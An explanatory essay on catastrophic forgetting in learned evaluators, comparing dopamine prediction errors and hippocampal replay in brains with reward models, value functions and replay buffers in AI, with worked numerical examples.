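# Catastrophic forgetting and the continual updating of learned evaluators in brains and AI

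## What is a learned evaluator, and what keeps it accurate?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier learning that occurs when a neural network trains on new material. It matters a good deal for learned evaluators, which judge how good a situation, an action or an answer is. Brains contain evaluators, such as the circuits that predict whether a food will taste sweet or a step will hurt. AI developers also build them. For example, a reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's answers, and the scores shape that system's behaviour. In both brains and AI, new evidence keeps arriving after an evaluator has become good at its task. Its judgements become outdated if it doesn't learn from this evidence, but training on it may make the evaluator worse at what it already judged well.

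An evaluator's ground truth is the signal it learns to predict. In a brain, this is a signal such as sweetness or pain, which innate circuits produce without learning. For a reward model, it is human judgements. Despite its name, ground truth is only a training target and can be misleading. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no sugar, and a person comparing two answers may prefer a fluent one that contains a mistake. An evaluator can therefore predict its ground truth perfectly and still misjudge whether a food contains sugar or an answer is correct.

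### Prediction and correction in the brain

A brain circuit might learn to predict how sweet the next bite of a peach will taste. It can use any input the rest of the brain supplies, such as the peach's colour, smell and softness. Just after the bite, the tongue sends a signal of its actual sweetness. If the circuit predicted 0.7 on a sweetness scale for a hard green peach and the taste was 0.2, the error is −0.5. The connections from the inputs that were active just before the bite then weaken, so the circuit predicts less sweetness for the next hard green peach.

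Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls a circuit of this kind a short-term predictor and has built a theory of motivation on it. The predictor receives context signals and outputs a prediction. A fraction of a second later, a supervisory signal shows what the prediction should have been, which gives both the direction and the size of the error. A reward or punishment alone is less informative, because the animal must find out by trial and error what to change.

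Most things worth predicting are more than a fraction of a second away. Byrnes's model handles this by feeding the prediction back as its own target. While a person walks to the kitchen to get a peach, no taste arrives, so the inborn circuitry provisionally uses the prediction as the target. The error is then zero, and no connection changes as long as the context stays the same. When the taste arrives, the inborn circuitry overrides the prediction and learning resumes. The circuit can also learn before any taste arrives if the context changes. If the person finds the fruit bowl empty, the prediction drops, and the new, lower prediction serves as the target for the earlier one. But only the overrides bring in ground truth, and without them the circuit would only be making its predictions consistent with one another.

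All of this is Byrnes's hypothesis. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The essay does find suggestive support in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron sending signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for associative learning. This is roughly how a bank of separately supervised predictors might look.

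Dopamine has a much longer experimental record as a carrier of errors. A reward prediction error is the difference between the value an animal experiences and the value it expected. In temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, the expectation comes from a value function V, a learned estimate of total future reward. The error at each moment is

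δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number a little below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a tone comes one second before a drop of juice worth 1, and ignore the discount. On the first trial the tone has no value, so the juice produces an error of +1. After training the tone has a value of 1. Now the unannounced tone produces the error of +1, because value jumps from 0 to 1 when it sounds, and the juice produces none, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is −1.

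Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported almost this pattern in macaques in 1997. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount that 55 to 80% of the midbrain dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, held steady at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that in control rats, the changes in firing were largest just after the experimenters altered the reward and faded as the animals learned the new arrangement, as an error signal should. The effect was clearer across the population than in individual neurons, as only 13 of 44 neurons changed significantly for unexpected rewards and 7 for missing ones.

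Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning. Better evidence comes from blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats. An animal that already predicts food from one cue learns little about a second cue added alongside it, because no prediction error is left to drive learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons under these conditions, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

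Researchers still dispute what these errors are about. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, which had no value. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* treats such findings as complications that don't overturn the core account. Dudhabhate and Costa are less sure, and expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to drop it. Costa's own results still fit the idea of prediction error, but broaden what it covers. This section relies only on the brain having a signal that shrinks as predictions improve and returns when events depart from them.

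### Scores from human choices

A reward model gets its ground truth from people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers held conversations with a language model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one (or the more harmful one, when probing for bad behaviour). Each choice yields a preference pair, which is two replies to the same prompt with a label marking the one the person preferred.

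Someone who picks A over B has not given either answer a number, so training has to extract numbers from choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 50%. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 82%.

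The training loss is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. If the crowdworker chose A, the loss is 0.20, and the push to raise A's score relative to B's has strength 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the crowdworker chose B, the loss is 1.70, and the push is in the other direction with strength 0.82. Much as with dopamine, the correction is the outcome minus the prediction, but here the outcome is a choice rather than an amount of juice.

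The trained reward model then stands in for the crowdworkers. The policy, meaning the model that answers, receives a prompt and writes a reply. The reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Bai and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting point:

total reward = r − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

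KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the initial policy's. They set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 of a point. They suspected it might be unnecessary. They also said they had no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, beyond precedent and simplicity, and thought it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily.

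### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Developers mostly test reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match people's actual choices. Among pairs in which a calibrated model gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. The level and spread of the scores are separate properties. Simple arithmetic on the example above shows how they all differ.

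| Change to the scores | r(A) | r(B) | Higher score | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | A | 82% |
| Add 100 to both | 102.0 | 100.5 | A | 82% |
| Triple both | 6.0 | 1.5 | A | 99% |
| Divide both by 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | A | 54% |

If 82% was the right probability, tripling the scores doesn't change the ranking but makes the model badly overconfident. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, as it would be if it gave 50% to every pair and the answers were in random order.

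Reward models can be well calibrated, within limits. Bai and colleagues found very good calibration in models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slight underconfidence in models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. They claimed good calibration only for answers that resembled the training data and scored within the range they had tested. Calibration got worse at higher scores, which is a problem because training pushes the policy toward them.

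In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined how closely calibration and accuracy correlate across the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each model scores four candidate answers. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints. They tentatively suggest that confidence tracks correctness poorly in such tasks because a small slip makes the whole answer wrong. High accuracy is therefore some evidence of good calibration, but it doesn't replace measuring calibration directly.

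Adding a constant c to every score, as the table does with 100, changes no predicted preference, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can depend on the prompt. A reward model could score every answer about peaches near 5 and every answer about tax law near −3 without contradicting any preference pair, because each pair compares two answers to the same prompt. Preference data do not fix the zero point, so when Bai and colleagues wanted to compare several of their models, they had to add an offset to give them all the same average score on the test data.

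A shift of this kind is harmless in principle for training a policy, because every possible answer to the prompt gains the same amount and the best policy stays the best. It can cause errors when a system blocks all answers below a fixed score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer for safety gates and similar uses. Choices between two options leave the zero point of the scores undetermined, but the taste predictor learns from amounts, which fix it. If all its predictions rose by 0.3, every taste would come in 0.3 below expectation, and the errors would push the predictions back down.

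A reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, because those scores barely indicate which answers to favour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, and can do worse than a much less accurate one. The proof of this comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the result. The same reward model can also give widely varying scores to one policy's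 answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no benchmark that tests the reward model alone can measure this variance.

### New evidence and old judgements

Further training can damage any of these properties. Suppose a reward model ranks 85% of medical pairs correctly, but only 60% after a week of training on programming pairs alone. This would be catastrophic forgetting in its simplest form. Training could also do subtler damage. The model might still rank 85% of medical pairs correctly while its confidence matches less closely how often it is right. The zero point for medical prompts could also shift, which testing on new medical pairs would not reveal.

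The same connections hold both old and new learning. If they change easily, new examples can overwrite what the evaluator learned before, but if they barely change, it learns little from the new examples. This is called the stability–plasticity trade-off. Interleaving eases it by mixing old and new examples during training, here medical pairs with programming pairs, so that if a change helps with one kind but hurts the other, training quickly counteracts it. Interleaving requires either keeping the old examples or regenerating them, as the brain may do when it replays past activity during rest.

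Brains and reward models handle this trade-off differently. Throughout life, every meal tests a person's taste predictor against how the food actually tastes, and the predictor somehow has to retain what it learned about foods the person hasn't eaten in years. A reward model's weights usually stay fixed while it is used to train a policy, so no new human choices correct its scores, however odd the policy's answers become.

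An evaluator can also be updated at intervals. Bai and colleagues collected fresh comparisons on the replies of their newest policies, updated both the reward models and the policies about once a week, and kept the earlier comparisons in the training data. They did this partly to keep training the reward model on the kind of answers that an improving policy writes. Between updates, each policy still trained against a fixed evaluator.

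## Why does training on new judgements overwrite old ones?

Neural network researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning could disturb old learning stored in the same weights, but they tended to describe the damage as mild or easy to avoid. Experiments at the end of the decade showed that new learning could erase the old almost completely.

### The first demonstrations

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported training a small neural network to add. Its 28 input units coded two digits and an arithmetic operation, 50 hidden units combined them, and 24 output units coded the answer. They used backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting it to reduce that error. They first trained the network on the "ones" facts, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the "twos" facts,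 such as 2 + 4 and 7 + 2, and kept testing it on the ones.

The network's accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two, according to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989). A later review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five rounds of training, 1% after ten, and zero after fifteen. Yet the same network could learn all the sums when it practised them in random order.

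French compares the result with a 1959 study in which Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The people forgot the old pairs gradually, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot catastrophically in a similar task.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same weakness in networks that modelled recognition, the judgement of whether an item is familiar. He trained them on items one after another, as in memory experiments with people. Well-learned items faded rapidly as the networks learned new ones. With further learning, the networks' ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones either declined or rose and fell. Recognition is closer to an evaluator's task than addition is, because it depends on a score that separates one kind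 of item from another.

Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected that the rigid training schedule was largely responsible for the forgetting in the addition experiment. They rebuilt the network and found the same forgetting. It answered an average of 8.6 of the 16 ones facts correctly after one run through the twos, 2.8 after five runs, and 2 after 40. But when they brought the ones back, mixed with new "threes" facts, five runs raised the score on the ones to 15.6. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were no harder, so its weights must still have held some information about the ones.

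Fast relearning is only partly reassuring. French notes that later work found cases in which the old learning did not come back so easily. And even if an evaluator could relearn the old examples quickly, it gives bad verdicts in use until someone supplies them again.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also tried phasing new facts in while phasing old ones out, which they thought was closer to how children learn arithmetic. This time the network still got 91% of the ones facts right after 35 runs without practising them. So the order of training matters a great deal. They accepted that recognition experiments like Ratcliff's present items in strict sequence, which limits this defence. A reward model that trains for a week on programming comparisons alone also receives its data in strict sequence.

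Order may matter in animals too. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. French interprets the slow return as catastrophic forgetting, but the evidence is indirect, because a rat might remember the old delay and still be slow to give up the current one.

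### How one update changes another judgement

A short calculation shows why the damage occurs. Let f(x) be a network's output for an example x. Its gradient, g(x), is a list with one number for each weight, giving how much f(x) would change for a small increase in that weight. Training on a new example changes the weights by

Δw = η · e · g(new)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and e is the correction, positive if the output should rise and negative if it should fall. To find the effect on an old example, multiply the change in each weight by the old output's sensitivity to that weight, and add up the results:

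Δf(old) ≈ η · e · [g(old) · g(new)]

The term in square brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. The old output moves in the same direction as the new one if this product is positive, in the opposite direction if it is negative, and not at all if it is zero. How far it moves also depends on e, so a surprising example changes old judgements more than one the network already handles well.

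For a reward model, f can be the margin of a preference pair. The correction e is then 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer people preferred.

A very simple reward model might score answers on two features, detail and length, each with a weight of 1. In an old preference pair, the preferred answer had one more unit each of detail and length than the rejected answer, a difference of (1, 1). The margin between their scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so the model assigns this preference a probability of 88%. In a new pair, the preferred answer had one more unit of detail but two fewer units of length, a difference of (1, −2). The margin is 1 − 2 = −1, so the model assigns this preference a probability of only 27%.

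In a linear model like this one, the gradient of a margin is the feature difference. The inner product of the old and new differences is (1 × 1) + (1 × −2) = −1, and the inner product of the new difference with itself is 1 + 4 = 5. Every update on the new pair therefore lowers the old margin by one fifth as much as it raises the new one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the new margin by about 0.37 and lowers the old one by about 0.07.

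Suppose training continues on the new pair alone until its margin reaches 5. The new margin has risen by 6, so the old one has fallen by 1.2.

| Weights (detail, length) | Old margin | P for the old pair | New margin | P for the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), before the update | 2 | 88% | −1 | 27% |
| (2.2, −1.4), after training on the new pair alone | 0.8 | 69% | 5 | 99% |
| (3, 0), another possible solution | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |

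The model still ranks the old pair correctly, so a test of ranking accuracy would not show the damage. But if people prefer that kind of answer 88% of the time, the model has become badly underconfident. Its confidence in the new pair has reached 99% from a single comparison. Much more training would also reverse the old ranking, once the new margin passed 9. The correction shrinks as the margin grows, so reaching 9 would take roughly 50 times as much training as reaching 5.

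The model had enough capacity to keep both judgements. Weights of (3, 0), which reward detail and ignore length, give both pairs a margin of 3. Weights of (3, −1) would have given the new pair its margin of 5 and kept the old margin at 2. Training on the new pair alone missed these solutions because nothing in its data favoured them over (2.2, −1.4). Some methods look for such solutions by using projection to remove the part of each update that would disturb old outputs.

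Interleaving the two pairs would have prevented most of the damage. If training gives them equal weight, the old margin dips only to about 1.8 before both margins rise. Hetherington and Seidenberg got essentially the same forgetting with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, which suggests that capacity was not the problem.

The formula is exact for a linear model. In a network with hidden layers, the gradients change as the weights change, so the formula is reliable only for small steps. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts earlier learning.

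### Why networks need some overlap

The way McCloskey and Cohen coded digits helps to explain why their network did so badly. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, and digits that differed by one shared two of them. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were therefore nearly the same, although the answers differ. An update that corrected one answer would have strongly affected the other.

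Overlap helps when examples agree. Suppose people had instead preferred a new answer with two more units of detail and one more unit of length, a difference of (2, 1). The inner product with the old pair would have been 3, so training on the new pair would have raised the old pair's margin. This is how a network generalises to examples it hasn't trained on. French traces catastrophic forgetting to the same shared weights that make generalisation possible.

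He had tried to reduce the overlap by "sharpening" the hidden layer, so that each input strongly activated only a few units. This reduced forgetting considerably as long as the network did not have to learn too many patterns. But networks with such sparse codes were worse at generalising to new examples and at telling examples apart.

New learning can also overwrite old under a more biological learning rule than backpropagation. González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020), in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, simulated a small piece of cortex in which connections strengthened or weakened according to the timing of the neurons' firing. Learning a second firing sequence left the first intact when each was trained in a separate group of neurons, but when one group was trained on a sequence and then on its reverse, continued training on the reverse erased the original. The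 simulation shows that sharing connections can lead to overwriting under this rule, though it isn't evidence of what happens in a living cortex.

An evaluator could avoid overlap between situations by storing each judgement in its own cell of a table. It would then learn nothing about situations it had not met, and it could still lose an old judgement if a new task assigned a different value to the same cell. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents with such tables to reach a goal on one graph and then on another, and measured how much worse they became at the first task. The severity of forgetting varied widely over a hundred trials, and she found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own. Similarity might be a poor guide to forgetting in networks too, partly because the inner products in the formula are large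 for similar examples, which helps if their judgements agree but hurts if they conflict.

Earlier training can reduce the conflict. French reports that McRae and Hetherington trained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain before teaching them new items, and catastrophic interference disappeared. The networks had already learned the domain's regularities, so the new items required few changes that would harm old ones. Developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on huge amounts of text, and gradients for different tasks may be nearly perpendicular in networks of that size, so the 1989 results probably overstate the danger to reward models. But *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually.

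### How value functions spread errors

A reward model learns from human choices, so even if training on programming answers damages its judgement of medical answers, the labels on both kinds of pair stay the same. A value function has less protection from this damage because part of its training target is its own estimate of what comes next. Byrnes's taste predictor is in a similar position while a person walks to the kitchen.

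In Q-learning, a common form of temporal-difference learning, the evaluator is a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves the estimate toward the target

y = r + γ · max Q(next state, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because it updates estimates from other estimates.

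An error in one estimate can therefore spread to estimates that interference did not change directly. Suppose a corridor leads from room A through room B to room C, where there is a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the correct values for C, B and A are 10, 9 and 8.1. Training on an unrelated task then lowers the estimate for C from 10 to 5. The next update in B has a target of 4.5 instead of 9, and if B's estimate falls to that target, the next update in A has a target of about 4, even though nothing in the corridor has changed. The estimates recover only after the agent collects the reward in C again and further updates pass the correction back to B and A.

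Taking the maximum makes overestimates especially likely to spread. If two actions have estimated values of 5 and 3, the target uses the 5. Mistakenly lowering the 3 to 1 doesn't affect the target, but mistakenly raising it to 8 means the target uses the 8 instead. An evaluator that forgets an action is dangerous makes this second kind of error, because it overestimates the action's value.

Shared weights can also move the target along with the estimate. Suppose a value function has one weight, w, and estimates the value of state A as w and of state B as 2w. A leads to B, B ends the episode, and neither gives any reward, so the correct value of both is zero. Starting from w = 1 with γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, above the current estimate of 1. Training on A raises w, which raises the estimate for B by twice as much and so raises the target for A again. With a learning rate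 of 0.1, w grows by 8% at every update and more than doubles in ten. Training on B would stop this, since its target is zero and each update on it cuts w by 40%. The growth happens only if training keeps using A and leaves out B.

### Replay buffers and forgotten dangers

A deep Q-network (DQN), well known for learning Atari games, estimates Q with a neural network. An agent's successive experiences tend to be similar, so training on them in order would resemble McCloskey and Cohen's strict sequence, with a long stretch in one part of a game followed by a long stretch in another. A DQN instead stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This interleaves older and newer experiences, and the network can train on each stored step many times.

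However, the buffer can only interleave experiences it still holds, and an evaluator's success affects which new ones are added. An agent with good value estimates avoids danger, so fewer and fewer of its new experiences contain any. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argued in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that DQNs therefore repeatedly forget dangers, return to them and relearn them.

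Suppose an agent falls off a ledge 1,000 times during its first 100,000 steps and never falls again. If the buffer keeps the latest million steps, the last fall drops out by step 1.1 million. If it keeps everything, falls make up 1% of the stored steps at step 100,000 but only 0.01% at step 10 million. They would still influence training, but very little compared with everything else the network has to fit.

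Lipton and colleagues built a toy game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the cycle. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and its position is a number between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves about 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. Going past either edge ends the episode. The best strategy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with continued training it ended up always moving right, probably because falls had become rare in the data and the remaining examples mostly showed higher positions earning more reward.

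They saw a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. A perfect player would never drop the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. They argued that a larger penalty for failure would not solve the problem, because the penalty stops influencing the estimates once the failures leave the buffer.

Their remedy was to add a separate evaluator for danger. They called it a fear model and trained it to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the "fear radius". Whenever the agent met a catastrophe, the states leading up to it went into a permanent danger buffer. Other states went into a safe buffer, and each training batch for the fear model drew half its examples from each. However rare catastrophes became in the agent's life, they still supplied half of the fear model's training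 data. The Q-network's target then became

y = r + max Q(next state, a′) − λ · F(next state)

where F is the predicted probability of catastrophe and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a short radius gave uneven results. In the bad runs, the fear model warned of danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. A radius of 20 worked better. The fear model also raised scores in three Atari games, although in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before.

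These experiments show that agents can return to catastrophes they had learned to avoid, but it is less clear how much of the fear model's benefit came from preventing forgetting. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophes more often for the ordinary DQN, which should have helped if missing examples were the whole problem, but it gave no improvement. The fear model also supplied a new signal, a graded warning before the catastrophe, which may explain much of the benefit. It must do so in the Atari game Freeway, where the ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit and so had no successful strategy to forget.

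The method also needs someone to specify in advance what counts as a catastrophe, and its penalty can discourage useful actions. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a perfect fear model, the loss in average reward is at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy enters a danger zone. If ε is 1%, this bound is 0.005 for λ = 0.5, their Atari setting, and 0.4 for λ = 40, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. More recently, *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) explored fear signals for artificial agents, drawing on the roles of the amygdala and hippocampus in biological fear.

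A reward model could go through a similar cycle. Suppose early comparisons train it to give insulting answers low scores. The policy stops writing insults, so later comparisons contain hardly any. If developers update the reward model on the later comparisons alone, nothing in the data keeps those scores low. They might stay low if the new gradients barely overlap with the old ones, but they might rise if, for instance, people come to prefer blunter answers and the network represents bluntness and rudeness in similar ways. Tests on the policy's current answers would not reveal the change, because those answers contain no insults. Keeping earlier comparisons in the training data, as Bai and colleagues did, guards against this if they remain a large enough share of the data.

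## How could a brain learn new things without losing old ones?

Interleaving protects a neural network's old judgements, but someone has to keep supplying the old examples. Nobody does this for a brain, which learns from events in whatever order they happen and may go years between encounters with a food or a place. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that brains cope by using two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, stores new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns slowly from many experiences, including recent ones that the hippocampus repeatedly replays to it. Researchers call this the theory of complementary learning systems.

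### A fast learner and a slow one

The theory grew out of a puzzling pattern of memory loss. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, known as HM, after surgeons had removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. He could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost many from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and intellect seemed intact. In some later patients the loss reached back 15 years or more and was worst for recent memories. Lasting memories must therefore end up outside the hippocampus, and the move can take years. McClelland and colleagues asked why the brain doesn't store them in the cortex from the start.

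Suppose someone eats oysters and falls ill. According to the theory, the meal produces a pattern of activity across the cortex, and the connections involved change slightly, but not enough on their own for the person to recall the meal later. Pathways through the entorhinal cortex, a small region beside the hippocampus, carry a compressed version of the pattern to the hippocampus, which stores it by making large changes to its own connections.

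The hippocampus can make large changes to its connections without overwriting old memories because its code is sparse. Only a small share of its neurons fire in any one situation, and each responds to a particular combination of features, such as oysters in a certain restaurant, rather than to oysters in general. If each event activated a random 2% of 1,000 neurons, two events would share less than one of their 20 active neurons on average, compared with about 90 of 300 if each event activated 30%. When activity is sparse enough that events share few neurons, the inner product of their gradients is close to zero, so storing one event barely changes what was stored about the other.

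Later, a fragment of the stored pattern, such as the smell of the harbour, can reactivate the rest. The pattern can also reactivate without a cue while the person rests or sleeps. Return pathways then recreate the original pattern in the cortex, where the connections change slightly again. After enough repetitions, the cortex can produce the pattern by itself. The theory explains consolidation as this gradual transfer.

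The cortex has to learn in small steps because its task is to extract what many experiences have in common. A simple case is an estimate w of how sweet peaches are, which moves a fraction ε of the way toward each new taste x:

w ← w + ε(x − w)

With ε = 1, the estimate is the taste of the last peach. Smaller values average over more peaches. If the peaches vary independently, the estimate eventually becomes as accurate as a plain average of (2 − ε)/ε of them, which is 3 for ε = 0.5, 19 for ε = 0.1 and 199 for ε = 0.01. But smaller values also make the estimate slower to adapt. If shops switch to a sweeter variety, the estimate needs one peach to move halfway to the new average at ε = 0.5, about 7 at ε = 0.1 and 69 at ε = 0.01.

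McClelland and colleagues give a second reason for changing connections in small steps. Changing one connection alters the effect of changing the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo one another. This reason is strongest in networks with several layers.

The hippocampus can't do all the brain's learning, because it uses a sparse code, and French found that sparse codes generalise badly. A lesson about one harbour restaurant, for example, would not carry over to another.

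### Adding a penguin to what a network knows

McClelland and colleagues made their case with a network that David Rumelhart had designed. It took a living thing, such as a robin, and a relation, such as "can", as input and had to switch on every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it with 500 passes through a set of facts about plants and animals. It first learned to represent plants differently from animals, and later to separate trees from flowers and birds from fish.

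These shared representations let the network generalise. In a further test, the network learned only one fact about sparrows, that they are birds, interleaved with the old facts. It then gave sparrows all the properties that robins and canaries share.

A penguin is harder to add because it can swim but can't fly. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network about penguins in two ways, with the same learning rate. In focused training, the network received only the penguin facts, repeatedly. In interleaved training, it received them along with the full set of old facts. Over 100 presentations of the penguin, they tracked the network's errors on the penguin and on 15 older questions about what things can do.

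The network learned about penguins much faster with focused training, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since penguins and fish can do the same things, while its answers about other birds got much worse. The equivalent in an evaluator would be one bad oyster lowering the predicted value of all seafood. With interleaved training, the network needed many more presentations to learn about penguins but showed hardly any interference. Repeated training on the old facts kept correcting the weights until the network found a solution in which the penguin was an exception.

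The researchers could interleave old and new items because they still had the original training set. In their theory, the hippocampus supplies the new material and continued experience supplies much of the old. That works for robins, which people keep seeing, but less well for a food someone hasn't eaten in years. A brain would have less to revisit if it needed only the old items that overlap with the new one. González and colleagues mention this kind of interleaving among the methods that have worked in artificial networks. If experience doesn't supply those old items, the brain would have to reactivate the memories itself.

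### Evidence from animals and patients

A simulation can show why two learners would be useful, but not that brains have them. The best evidence for the transfer comes from lesion experiments. Rats normally freeze when they return to a place where they heard tones paired with shocks. Kim and Fanselow damaged rats' hippocampi at different times after this training. Rats lesioned within 24 hours showed no sign of remembering the place, while those lesioned later remembered it much better. Winocur found the same pattern in rats that had learned a food preference from another rat. In monkeys, Zola-Morgan and Squire found that lesions severely impaired memory for objects learned two or four weeks before surgery, but not for objects learned earlier.

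McClelland and colleagues emphasize that the rats did better when the lesion came later, because this implies that something strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus before the lesion. If the hippocampus had held a quickly fading copy and the cortex had held a separate, lasting copy from the start, a longer wait would have given the cortical copy more time to fade, and the rats should have done worse.

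The rats that forgot the place still feared the tone, so a simple evaluation of one cue can survive without the hippocampus even when the evaluation of a whole situation still depends on it.

Recordings from rats support the idea of replay. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept in a different apparatus. These correlations were absent during sleep before the exploration. McClelland and colleagues admitted they had little direct evidence that the hippocampus recreated the patterns in the cortex. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* (German, Cui and colleagues, 2023) cites later recordings in which hippocampal replay was synchronised with cortical activity. This fits the theory, but synchrony alone doesn't show that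 the cortex learned from the replay, let alone that replay protected its older memories.

People who learn new words also show a delay that fits the theory. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* (Gaskell, 2024) describes experiments with invented words such as "cathedruke". People recognised these words almost perfectly soon after training. The new words slowed their recognition of "cathedral" only later, a sign that old and new words had begun to compete in the same vocabulary. This slowing appeared after 12 hours that included a night's sleep, but not after 12 hours awake. Sleep might help only by sparing people from hearing other words, although Gaskell also cites a link between the overnight changes and particular sleep rhythms.

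Focused practice may damage a real cortex too. According to McClelland and colleagues, Michael Merzenich found that highly repetitive movements made neurons in the relevant sensory areas respond less distinctly, and that the affected limb lost coordination. Interleaved practice on varied exercises corrected the problem in monkeys and people. Their source was a personal communication, and a movement disorder is only loosely similar to forgetting a fact or a preference.

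### A simulated night's sleep

González and colleagues also tested whether sleep could undo the damage in their simulated cortex, which had lost a firing sequence by learning its reverse. The sequence ran through five groups of ten neurons, from A to E. Performance on the original sequence fell back to its untrained level after 400 seconds of training on the reverse. In the sleep experiment, they stopped this training at 300 seconds, when the original was damaged but still partly there.

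They then cut off the network's input and switched it to a state resembling slow-wave sleep, in which its neurons alternate between active and silent periods less than once a second. When it "woke", a signal to the first group of neurons produced a more complete version of the original sequence than before sleep. The reverse sequence and a third sequence, stored in different neurons, had also improved.

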